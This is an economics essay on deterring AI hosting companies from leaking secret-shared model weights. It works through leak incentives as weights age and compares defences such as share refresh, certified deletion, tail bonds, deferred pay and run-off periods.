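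Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, estimated what future business was worth to Kenyan rose exporters. The exporters sold to regular foreign buyers under agreements that courts could hardly enforce, and they could sell their roses at auction instead. When auction prices peaked, an exporter that kept supplying its regular buyer gave up an immediate gain, so the relationship must have been worth at least as much to the exporter as that gain. By this measure, older relationships were worth more.

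A developer could use the same method on its hosts. Other customers might offer a host $500 million more for the same machines when the host could switch without penalty. If the host keeps serving the developer at the contract price, the relationship is probably worth at least $500 million to it. The developer can't tell whether the host would refuse $3 billion without seeing it turn down an offer that large. The estimate also goes out of date as the contract runs down, because a host near its last payment has much less reason to refuse.

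## When the model becomes obsolete before the contract ends

So far the leak payoff has stayed at $3 billion however long the host waited. Real weights lose value as newer models overtake them, often well before a hosting contract ends. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, for example, runs until July 2033. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The hosting profit from a model also shrinks as customers move to its successors, so how ageing affects a host's honesty depends on whether the leak payoff or the hosting profit falls faster.

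### Two rates of decline

Suppose the leak payoff falls by a fraction a each year, so that after t years it is g(1 − a)ᵗ. The hosting profit that depends on this model falls by a fraction b each year. If the next payment is π, the one after it is (1 − b)π, and so on. In an open-ended relationship, these payments are worth

V = δπ/(1 − δ(1 − b)).

A year later, every remaining payment is smaller by the fraction b, and so is V. After t years, the host stays honest if

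g(1 − a)ᵗ ≤ V(1 − b)ᵗ,

which is the same as

g/V ≤ ((1 − b)/(1 − a))ᵗ.

If a is larger than b, the right-hand side grows every year and the condition gets easier to meet. If b is larger, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and every host eventually fails to meet the condition.

In the running example, V is $9 billion if the profit never falls, but only $3.21 billion if it falls by 20 percent a year. (If it falls by more than 22 percent, V is below the $3 billion payoff from the start.) At 20 percent, the outcome depends on how quickly the weights lose value:

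| Years from now | V, profit falling 20% a year | Leak payoff, falling 50% a year | Leak payoff, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.21 billion | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| 1 | $2.57 billion | $1.50 billion | $2.70 billion |
| 2 | $2.06 billion | $0.75 billion | $2.43 billion |
| 3 | $1.65 billion | $0.38 billion | $2.19 billion |

When all the values are constant, a host with no end date either leaks at once or never leaks. When b is larger than a, it may do best to wait and leak later. The host in the last column does best to collect four payments and then leak, which is worth $3.64 billion today, compared with $3.21 billion for never leaking.

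Retiring the model ends its hosting profit. If the developer retires it after two years, V for the host facing the 50 percent decline falls from $2.06 billion to zero, while the weights are still worth $0.75 billion to that host. A retirement date known in advance is worse, because the host then expects only two payments, worth $1.55 billion, and would rather leak on the first day. For a host that earns money only from this model, a retirement date has the same effect as the end of a contract.

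### Cheating when demand is falling

Economists have studied a similar problem among firms that secretly cooperate to keep prices high while demand rises and falls. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, found that a firm gains most by undercutting the others during a boom, but that firms find it hardest to cooperate during a recession, because the profit they would lose in a price war is then relatively low. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

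Whether payments are rising or falling matters as much for a host. If the next payment is $1 billion, V is $16.4 billion when later payments grow by 5 percent a year, $9 billion when they stay level and $4.7 billion when they shrink by 10 percent a year. A developer that looked only at this year's profit would treat the three hosts alike. But demand recovers after each recession in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, while customers who leave an old AI model seldom come back.

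Their result depends on how much a firm that cheats can still earn after the others punish it. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra, 2003) defines the loss from cheating as the firm's share of the high-price profits minus its profits during the punishment. When firms have little spare capacity, a punished firm keeps plenty of customers in a boom because its rivals can't serve everyone, so cooperation is hardest then. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) likewise found that if capacity is expensive enough, prices are generally lower in booms than in recessions.

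How much a host has to lose therefore depends on why the model declined. If customers have moved to rival developers, a host that loses the contract can rent its machines to those rivals, so it loses little. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, the host's alternatives are worse too, so π falls by less than its revenue from the developer does.

### How fast weights lose value

No market records the price of stolen weights as they age, but the price of the abilities they provide is one stand-in. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. They found that the cost fell thirteenfold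 a year on average, as mentioned earlier. If the leak payoff fell as fast, it would halve in just over three months.

Other measures give very different rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026, using benchmark scores to adjust for quality. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, or by 29 to 59 percent under other treatments of measurement error. Zhu also cites *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell fivefold to tenfold a year.

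| Measure | Yearly fall | Time to halve | What $3 billion becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a score, soon after a model first reaches it (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 2 months | $40 million |
| Cost of a score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3 months | $231 million |
| Cost of a score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months | $300 million to $600 million |
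| Cost of a score, two years later (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 5 months | $638 million |
| Price per token, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 40% | 16 months | $1.8 billion |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers models at all prices and levels of ability. Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but they include too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman and Bye's result.

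A thief's profit could disappear faster than the price falls. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that new frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A thief selling output from stolen weights still has the old model's running costs. If those are 15 cents per dollar of sales, a thirteenfold yearly price fall would wipe out the margin in about nine months. Better chips and software would lengthen that period somewhat, since they also make the old model cheaper to run.

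Prices are a worse guide to what a rival developer would pay to study the weights, because the rival may learn something from how the model works even after customers have stopped using it. Benchmark scores also leave out many abilities that buyers care about.

Hosting profit probably follows a different path, declining slowly at first, then faster as better models appear, and suddenly dropping to zero when the developer retires the model. Zhu found that the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year, because most of the improvement came from new models. If hosting profit followed those prices and the customers stayed, b would be about 7 percent and V would be more than $5 billion. But customers do switch, and posted prices don't show how many.

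### When a free model is just as good

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer another way to estimate how long stolen weights keep their value. A buyer has little reason to pay for a stolen model once a free one does the same work.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open-weight model to when that open-weight model became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Four other major open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind when their weights came out. In a May comparison using its own index, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

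The lag is longer for some abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos.

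A lag measures how long a substitute takes to appear but doesn't show how the price falls in the meantime. If buyers stopped paying as soon as a free model caught up overall, weights stolen on release day would be worthless after about three months. At the thirteenfold rate, they would still bring a host $1.56 billion at that point. Even with a matching score, the free model may not work as well for a particular buyer.

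The lag could also be misleading because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Hosts that hold shares of an unreleased model can sell a longer head start. But a rival developer that is only a month behind saves at most a month by buying the weights.

### Why fast ageing brings leaks forward

With a fixed contract and a constant leak payoff, a host in the running example does best to collect every payment and then leak. Fast ageing changes this. Suppose the host has shares of only one model, and its profit stays at $1 billion a year until the contract ends:

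| Fall in the leak payoff | Leaking now | Leaking after the last of five payments | Leaking after the last of three payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 billion | $5.46 billion | $4.63 billion |
| Half each year | $3.00 billion | $3.74 billion | $2.71 billion |
| Thirteenfold each year | $3.00 billion | $3.69 billion | $2.44 billion |

With three payments left, the host leaks now if the payoff falls by more than about 36 percent a year. With five left, it still waits. If the payoff fell thirteenfold each year, the weights would be worth about $8,000 to the host after the last of those five payments. That figure is probably too low, since Roodman and Bye found that prices fall more slowly over time, but the host would still gain very little by leaking at the end. Fast ageing therefore makes a long contract safer, but a host with a short contract may still leak before it ends.

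Waiting one more year pays if δ(π + g(1 − a)) is more than g, or

g < δπ/(1 − δ(1 − a)).

The limit on the right-hand side is $9 billion if the payoff doesn't fall, $1.64 billion if it halves every year and $0.97 billion if it falls thirteenfold every year. Waiting costs the host most while the model is new, so once the payoff is below this limit, a host that has waited will keep waiting until its payments end. The best time to leak is therefore either now or after the last payment.

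A developer worried about a short contract should therefore watch hosts most closely just after it hands over the shares. Slow detection is also a bigger problem, because the colluders may have made most of their money before the developer notices.

### Successor models

Over a five-year contract, the host usually receives shares of each new generation of model. On the last day, it may have weights that are only weeks old and worth the full $3 billion. The ageing of earlier models doesn't reduce the temptation to leak these newer weights.

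Successors also provide most of the income that keeps the host honest. If the profit from the current model halves every year, V from that model alone is $1.64 billion. If successors keep the total profit at $1 billion a year, V is $9 billion, so $7.36 billion of it comes from models the developer hasn't released yet. If a developer's next model disappoints, its hosts may become less trustworthy, even if they are still earning well from the current one.

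How the developer pays hosts also affects this. A host that rents out machines by the month loses no income when a model is retired, as long as the developer keeps renting the machines. A host that earns a fee for each use of a model loses that income when customers move to a successor running elsewhere. Monthly rental is therefore safer when an old model nears retirement, provided the developer can still withdraw its business after a leak.

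Three situations show how much the relationship matters. Here the leak payoff halves every year, and the old models are two years old:

| Situation | Leak payoff for one host | V |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, open-ended relationship | $0.75 billion | $9.00 billion |
| New model, one payment left | $3.00 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Retired model, no further business | $0.75 billion | Nothing |

An old model is safest while the host still earns money from its successors, because leaking it would risk all that income for little gain. The danger is greatest when the model is new and the contract is about to end, so a developer might withhold new models near the end of a contract. A host with a retired model and no further business has less to gain from leaking, but it also has no future hosting income to lose.

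But it still needs a partner. A host with an open-ended relationship would refuse, because it would lose $9 billion and the pair would gain only $1.5 billion.

A new release can also raise the risk of a leak while the hosting relationship is going well. Rotemberg and Saloner, in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), studied firms whose demand varies randomly, so that demand in one year does not help predict demand in the next. These firms are often most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because the immediate gain rises while the future loss stays the same. They respond by charging less in good years, which makes undercutting less profitable.

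A developer can't make its new weights less valuable in the same way. If each generation doubled the leak payoff while the hosting profit stayed at $1 billion a year, a host could gain $3 billion by leaking the first model, $6 billion by leaking the second and $12 billion by leaking the third. A V of $9 billion would deter a leak of the first two but not the third. The hosting profit has to grow as fast as the value of the newest model to keep the same protection.

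### Keeping or publishing retired weights

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models for at least as long as the company lasts, because it wants to be able to make them available again. The promise covers every model it releases publicly and those it uses significantly inside the company. Serving them all permanently would cost too much, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after its retirement as an exception, and The Decoder reports that the company has made no similar commitment for future models.

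Preserving a model takes storage but no computing, so a developer can keep retired weights in its own vault instead of leaving shares with the hosts. But moving the weights doesn't destroy any copies the hosts may have made. If the developer leaves the shares in place, each host's continuing profit needs to match what it could gain by leaking. For a gain of $0.75 billion, the host needs $83 million a year at a discount factor of 0.9. If the gain has fallen thirteenfold a year for two years, $2 million a year is enough.

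If a company promises to preserve a model's weights only for as long as it exists, the promise doesn't cover what happens to them if the company fails. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests arranging for others to take over until the weights are safe to release. Hosts could do this, but a developer that no longer exists can't promise them more business. Unless someone else paid them, keeping the weights secret would depend on the hosts' honesty and fear of the law.

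Publishing the old weights removes the financial motive to leak them, because nobody will pay for a file that is free to download. xAI did this with Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after the model came out. If hosts and buyers know the release date in advance, a buyer will pay only for the remaining months of exclusive use. The payoff from leaking then falls to zero by that date, but a host that intends to leak has more reason to do it early.

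### Old models that are still dangerous

A model can lose its commercial value long before it stops being dangerous, because customers can switch to a better model while an attacker only needs one that is good enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it placed six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 for each of the six browser releases tested.

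Publication also removes the developer's control over how people use the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Publishing a retired model to remove the hosts' temptation to leak it may therefore cause much of the harm that the developer wanted shared custody to prevent.

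The host's payoff from leaking may also stop falling at some point. Suppose a criminal group or a government would pay $100 million for a model with a dangerous ability, however old the model is. A host with no further business from the developer would be tempted to leak for as long as that offer stood. The temptation would end once an open-weight model had the same ability, because the buyer could download that model instead. Old weights are therefore most worth protecting if they have dangerous abilities that no open-weight model yet matches.

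## Closing the endgame: share refresh, bonds, deferred pay and run-off periods

A host whose contract has ended may still have a copy of its share, and it has no more hosting income to lose. The developer can try to make that copy useless, or it can make sure the host has money at stake until the weights have lost most of their value.

### Replacing the shares

*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) uses share refresh to stop a thief who breaks into one server at a time. The thief can steal one share this year and another next year if the shares never change, but has to steal k of them within the same week if the servers replace them every week.

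In the earlier example, three hosts held the secret number 37 as the points 62, 87 and 11 on a line, in arithmetic that wraps around at 101. A refresh takes four steps:

1. Each host draws a random line whose height at position zero is 0. Say the three slopes are 10, 40 and 70.
2. Each host privately sends every other host the height of its line at that host's position. Host 2 gets 20 from host 1 and 39 from host 3, and calculates 80 from its own line.
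3. Each host adds the three heights to its old share. For host 2 they come to 38 after wrapping around, so its share changes from 87 to 24.
4. Each host deletes its old share and the numbers it used to update it.

The new shares are 81, 24 and 68. They lie on a line with a different slope, but its height at zero is still 37 because the added lines all have height 0 there. A thief who combined host 1's old share with host 2's new one would get 100 instead of 37.

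A host could sabotage the model by adding a line that doesn't start at 0, so Herzberg and colleagues also include a check that exposes such lines. For model weights, the amount of data is a bigger problem. With a trillion weights at two bytes each, three hosts would send each other at least 12 terabytes in total per refresh. The developer could halve this by drawing the random lines itself and sending each host one file.

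The refresh works only if the hosts delete their old shares in step 4. If hosts 1 and 2 keep theirs, 62 and 87, they can calculate 37 at any later time, however many refreshes follow. Old shares are useless after a refresh only to a thief who has fewer than k of them, though *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which applies the same steps to a key for digital signatures, describes them as useless.

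Refresh limits which hosts can collude. If host A leaves and host D joins after the next refresh, their shares never belonged to the same set and can't be combined to recover the secret. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) shows how a group can hand a secret to new members without rebuilding it. In the example, twice host 1's new share minus host 2's new share gives the secret, 37. Host 1 therefore splits 2 × 81 among the new group, host 2 splits −24, and each new member adds the pieces it receives to get its own share. The new group can even use a different threshold. However, host A's old share can still be combined with any old shares that B and C kept, and *PIVOT*'s security proof assumes that honest members erase their old shares.

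With refresh, hosts' honesty today can also have a lasting effect. If two of the three hosts really delete their old shares, the third host's old share stays useless even if all three later go bankrupt or change owners. In general, n − k + 1 hosts must delete their old shares.

But a host that is honest only for the money has a reason not to. Keeping a copy costs little more than the storage. In the running example, with five payments left, the chance to leak after the last one is worth $1.77 billion today.

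### Can a host prove that it deleted its share?

A developer can't verify that a host has deleted an ordinary share. Bartusek and Raizes (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, point out that anyone who obtains one can copy it and store the copy. They propose shares made of quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. The holder deletes such a share by measuring it in a way that destroys the useful information and produces a result the developer can check. In their threshold scheme, the secret stays safe as long as an attacker never has k undeleted shares at once, even if it obtains many more over the years.

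Deletion has to happen before the hosts pool their shares, because it can't remove weights they have already rebuilt. The hosts would also have to store and compute with quantum states for an entire frontier model, but AI chips work only with ordinary data.

Ordinary devices can prove something weaker, namely that they have overwritten their own memory. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven ways to do this. In the oldest, a checker sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then a key, which the device uses to calculate a code from all the data and send it back. Because the key arrives last, the device has to store the data first, which leaves no room for the old contents. The three microcontrollers they tested had between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory, a tiny fraction of what a share of a frontier model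 needs.

Until 2019, every software-based protocol for proving that a device had erased its memory assumed that the device had no outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) presents three that time the device's replies to deter it from passing the work to a distant accomplice, whose answers would take longer to arrive. Gil-Pons and colleagues report that 71 timed exchanges can show that a device has erased 90 percent of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that it cheated.

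Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only one machine. A host could copy its share to another data centre and then erase the original machine as the developer asked.

The developer could instead deliver each share inside a sealed hardware module and collect the modules when the contract ends, since it can count returned modules but not copies of a file. Lin and colleagues warn that even holders who can't extract their shares can hand the modules to a buyer. The developer would also need a way to disable a missing module. Both measures depend on the hardware resisting a host that may have years to attack it.

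### Pieces that stop fitting together

Long and colleagues' Unextractable Protocol Models keeps changing the weights instead of relying on proof of deletion. Each participant holds a readable block of the model's layers. At regular intervals, two participants with neighboring blocks agree on a random matrix. One multiplies its weights by the matrix and the other by the inverse. These changes cancel out between current blocks, so the model gives the same answers, but they don't cancel out between blocks copied several changes apart.

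This adds far less overhead than computing on secret shares. For a model of about a billion weights with a change every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues report 3 percent more delay, 0.1 percent more network traffic and 10 percent more GPU memory. Two small models worked practically as well after 10,000 changes as before. A model assembled from mismatched pieces predicted text about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60 percent as much training as starting from scratch. All these experiments simulated the network on a single machine.

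The protection assumes that no attacker ever holds every block at once. For language models, an attacker needs all the blocks from within three consecutive changes. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this at roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ,

where T is the number of changes, p is here the fraction of machines the attacker controls, R is the number of copies of each block and s is the number of blocks. With 1 percent of the machines, three copies and ten blocks, the chance is about 1 in 29,000 over a million changes, which take nearly a year.

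Unlike an attacker with 1 percent of the machines, three hosting companies that each hold a third of the layers can assemble a working model by copying their blocks at an agreed moment. They may not even need to copy them at the same time. The participants on both sides of a boundary see each random matrix, and the system relies on them to discard it. Hosts that kept the matrices could convert old blocks to fit new ones. The method therefore suits a large network whose members come and go better than a few companies that stay for years.

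### How large a tail bond has to be

The developer can't take back a copy, but it can hold some of the host's money. A tail bond is money that the host posts and gets back only some time after its contract ends, if nobody has traced a leak to the host.

Let B be the size of the bond, and p the chance that the developer discovers a leak and traces it to the host before returning the money. Suppose the host leaks on the day its contract expires, when the leak is worth g, and would otherwise get the bond back T years later. If the bond earns no interest, it deters the leak when

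p·δᵀ·B ≥ g.

If a bond earns interest at the host's own discount rate, waiting to get it back costs the host nothing. The bond then deters leaking if pB ≥ g, where p is the chance of being caught, B is the size of the bond and g is the host's payoff from leaking. With an even chance of being caught and a payoff of $3 billion per host, each host has to post at least $6 billion. If the bond is held for two years without interest, that rises to $7.41 billion. If the developer can identify only one of two colluders, they lose only one bond between them, so each bond has to be at least $12 billion even with interest.

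A longer holding period gives the developer more time to find the leak. If it has a 20 percent chance of doing so each year, the bond has to be this large:

| Years held after expiry | Chance of tracing a leak by then | Bond without interest | Bond with interest at the host's discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $16.7 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2 | 36% | $10.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 3 | 49% | $8.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
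| 5 | 67% | $7.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10 | 89% | $9.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

However, a host can wait until its bond is returned and then leak. Whether this is profitable depends on how fast the weights lose value. If the payoff from leaking falls thirteenfold a year, as the price of a given level of AI performance has, it is only about $1.4 million when a three-year bond ends. If the payoff halves each year, it is still $375 million, and the host does best to collect the bond and then leak. So the developer has to hold the bond until the weights are worth almost nothing to the host.

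### Bonds and deferred pay

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that a government could keep its officials from taking bribes by paying them so well that they don't want to risk dismissal. That is expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging each official an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond, which an honest official gets back over the years through higher pay.

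Suppose a host decides just before each yearly payment whether to leak, and a leak has an even chance of being caught before the money arrives. To deter a $3 billion leak, the last payment has to include $6 billion of profit. A year earlier, that $6 billion is worth $5.4 billion to the host, so the payment due then, like every earlier one, needs to include only $600 million of profit. Just before the first payment, the whole series is worth $6 billion, so a host could pay an entrance fee of that size and still break even.

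A host can still sell its copy after the contract ends, unlike a retired official, who has no more favours to sell. The final $6 billion therefore has to be paid some years after that, when the weights are old.

The economist Edward Lazear applied similar reasoning to ordinary jobs in 1979. In his account, firms pay workers less than they produce when young and more when old. A worker caught shirking loses the high pay still to come. Older workers would then want to stay as long as possible, which is how Lazear explained mandatory retirement.

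Deferred pay would let a host build up a bond out of its profit. Suppose the developer withholds the host's entire $1 billion of profit each year for five years and adds interest at 11.1 percent, the host's discount rate:

| Payments made | At risk if the developer pays out the profit each year | At risk if the developer withholds the profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.69 billion | $3.69 billion |
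| One | $3.10 billion | $4.10 billion |
| Two | $2.44 billion | $4.55 billion |
| Three | $1.71 billion | $5.06 billion |
| Four | $0.90 billion | $5.62 billion |
| Five | Nothing | $6.24 billion |

With deferral, the amount the host stands to lose grows each year instead of shrinking, and by the end the developer holds slightly more than the $6 billion bond it needs. Deterrence is now weakest at the start, because an even chance of losing $3.69 billion doesn't outweigh a leak worth $3 billion. To close that gap, the host would have to post $2.31 billion of its own money when it signs the contract.

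### Why employers seldom ask for bonds

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) studies why firms don't use bonds more. In its simplest model, a firm can pay ordinary wages, spend nothing on monitoring and require a bond so large that even a small chance of losing it keeps workers honest. But in 1983, upfront bonds were rare, and about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Lang's *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?* uses the same puzzle to argue that economists should treat bonds as costly, because if they were free, no firm would pay to monitor its workers for shirking.

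For a hosting company, the main cost is tied-up capital. If its owners require a return of 10 percent and the bond earns 4 percent, a $6 billion bond costs the host $360 million a year. At a required return of 15 percent, the cost is $660 million. The host will want higher fees to cover this, which for three hosts would add at least $1.08 billion a year. Deferred pay doesn't avoid the cost, because the host still waits for its money.

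A host in financial trouble may be unable to post a $6 billion bond, and it also has the least future income to lose. Dickens and colleagues doubt that lack of cash explains why employees rarely post bonds, since firms could at least take what their workers can afford. A partial bond would help with hosts too. If a host that leaks has an even chance of being caught, each $1 billion of bond lowers its expected gain by $500 million.

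A bank could guarantee the rest for a fee. The guarantee deters a leak only if the host would have to repay the bank, so it has little effect on the owners of a company that is about to fail. The developer could also pay its bills late. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month for its full capacity, so paying two months late would withhold more than $6 billion. But most of that money covers the host's costs, and a host with little cash might have to borrow to replace it.

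The developer may also be tempted to invent a leak and keep the bond. A neutral escrow holder could keep the money and pay any forfeited bond to someone other than the developer, but Dickens and colleagues show why this only partly works. Even if a worker's bond would go to the Red Cross, the employer can threaten to have it forfeited unless the worker accepts lower pay. A developer could likewise use a $6 billion bond to demand lower hosting fees.

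The threat fails only if someone other than the developer decides whether a leak took place, under rules that both sides accepted in advance. The contract could, for example, require an independent expert to match the leaked weights to the developer's model and then find separate evidence against the host. Strict rules protect an honest host but make a real leak harder to prove. If they lower p from 50 to 20 percent, the bond has to rise from $6 billion to $15 billion. Looser rules make an honest host more likely to lose its bond by mistake, and even a 5 percent chance of losing $6 billion costs it $300 million on average.

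A developer that needs hosts for its next model also has a reputation to protect. Dickens and colleagues expect that large, established firms can more easily persuade workers to trust them with a bond. If fear of dishonest employers were the main obstacle to bonds, these firms would use larger bonds and pay lower wages, but they pay higher wages. Dickens and colleagues therefore put more weight on the law and workers' sense of fairness as obstacles.

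American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds the loss from the breach. This is a serious obstacle for an employer who is unlikely to catch a thief, because the bond has to be many times larger than the theft. A leak of frontier weights may cost the developer far more than $6 billion, so a court would have less reason to call the bond excessive. The bond would be harder to enforce if hosts used the weights privately, because the developer might struggle to show any loss. Declining to renew a contract carries less of this legal risk. Courts similarly tend to accept the firing of a shirking worker as a business decision, even if the worker loses more than the firm did.

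### Stopping new models before the contract ends

The developer can also reduce the value of what a host could leak when its contract ends. In a run-off period, the host keeps working and gets paid but receives no shares of new models. If the leak payoff falls thirteenfold a year, a one-year run-off reduces it from $3 billion to about $0.23 billion by the time the contract ends. With a 50% chance of catching a leak, the bond needed after expiry falls from $6 billion to $0.46 billion. If the payoff only halves each year, the bond still has to be $3 billion.

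But the host can leak at the start of the run-off, when its newest model is worth the full $3 billion and only one payment remains, with a present value of $0.9 billion. The most dangerous day therefore moves from the end of the contract to the day the developer delivers the last new model. On that day the developer still needs a bond of $5.1 billion. A one-year run-off mainly helps by letting the developer return most of the bond a year later, instead of holding all of it for several years after the contract ends.

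A run-off doesn't unravel year by year in the way that a fixed contract does. Once the new models stop, the weights age while the host still has payments to collect. If those payments are worth more than the leak on the day of the last delivery, and the leak payoff falls faster than the value of the payments, the host has no reason to leak until the contract is nearly over. For a host in the running example, this takes four payments if the developer is sure to catch a leak at once:

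| Payments left | Hosting profit still at risk | Leak payoff, halving each year | Leak payoff, falling thirteenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $3.10 billion | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Three | $2.44 billion | $1.50 billion | $231 million |
| Two | $1.71 billion | $750 million | $18 million |
| One | $0.90 billion | $375 million | $1.4 million |
| None | Nothing | $188 million | $0.1 million |

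The leak is worth more than the income at risk only after the last payment, and by then a small bond is enough to deter it. If the developer has only a 50% chance of catching a leak, it needs a bond of about $2.9 billion when the run-off starts.

Four years is a long time to pay a host that can't run new models. The developer could use that host's machines for older models or work that doesn't involve secret weights, but it would have to find another host for its newest model or run that model with fewer hosts. With 2-of-3 sharing, the two remaining hosts can keep the model running, but the service stops if either goes offline.

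A one-year run-off is worthwhile if it saves more on the bond than the developer loses by restricting the machines. Suppose the developer pays the host $8 billion a year. Without a run-off, a $6 billion bond held for three years after expiry costs the host about $1.1 billion if its owners require a 10 percent return and the bond earns 4 percent. With a run-off, if the payoff falls thirteenfold each year, the developer would hold only $0.46 billion for two years after expiry, which costs the host about $55 million. The run-off therefore saves roughly $1 billion, an eighth of a year's fee. If the restriction makes the machines more than about an eighth less useful to the developer, the larger bond is cheaper.

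### Renewing early

The developer can postpone the endgame by renewing each contract long before it expires. In the running example, if the developer is certain to catch a leak at once, future profit alone deters a $3 billion leak only while the host has at least four payments left. A five-year contract would therefore need renewing every year. If the chance of catching a leak is one in two, the host needs eleven payments left. The developer must also be able to cancel the added years after a leak.

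Deciding early whether to renew works well with a run-off period. If the developer decides not to renew while four payments remain, it can stop delivering new models that day, and the host starts its run-off with enough income at risk to deter a leak. If the developer waits until a year before expiry, it will already have given the host several newer models and will have only one payment left to withhold.

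This makes the developer less flexible, because it has to choose its hosts years ahead, when it knows little about future prices or its own need for computing. A host that knows the developer is afraid to let the contract get close to expiring can also ask for a higher fee at each renewal. The developer could limit these increases by agreeing on a pricing formula at the start, or by keeping another host ready to take over.

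A long notice period for both sides would also help, because the host may be the one that wants to leave. With 90 days' notice, as in the SpaceXAI contract, a $3 billion leak payoff would still be worth about $1.6 billion when the notice period ended, even if it fell at the thirteenfold yearly rate. A host that goes bankrupt may give no useful notice, so the developer would need the bond in escrow before trouble starts.
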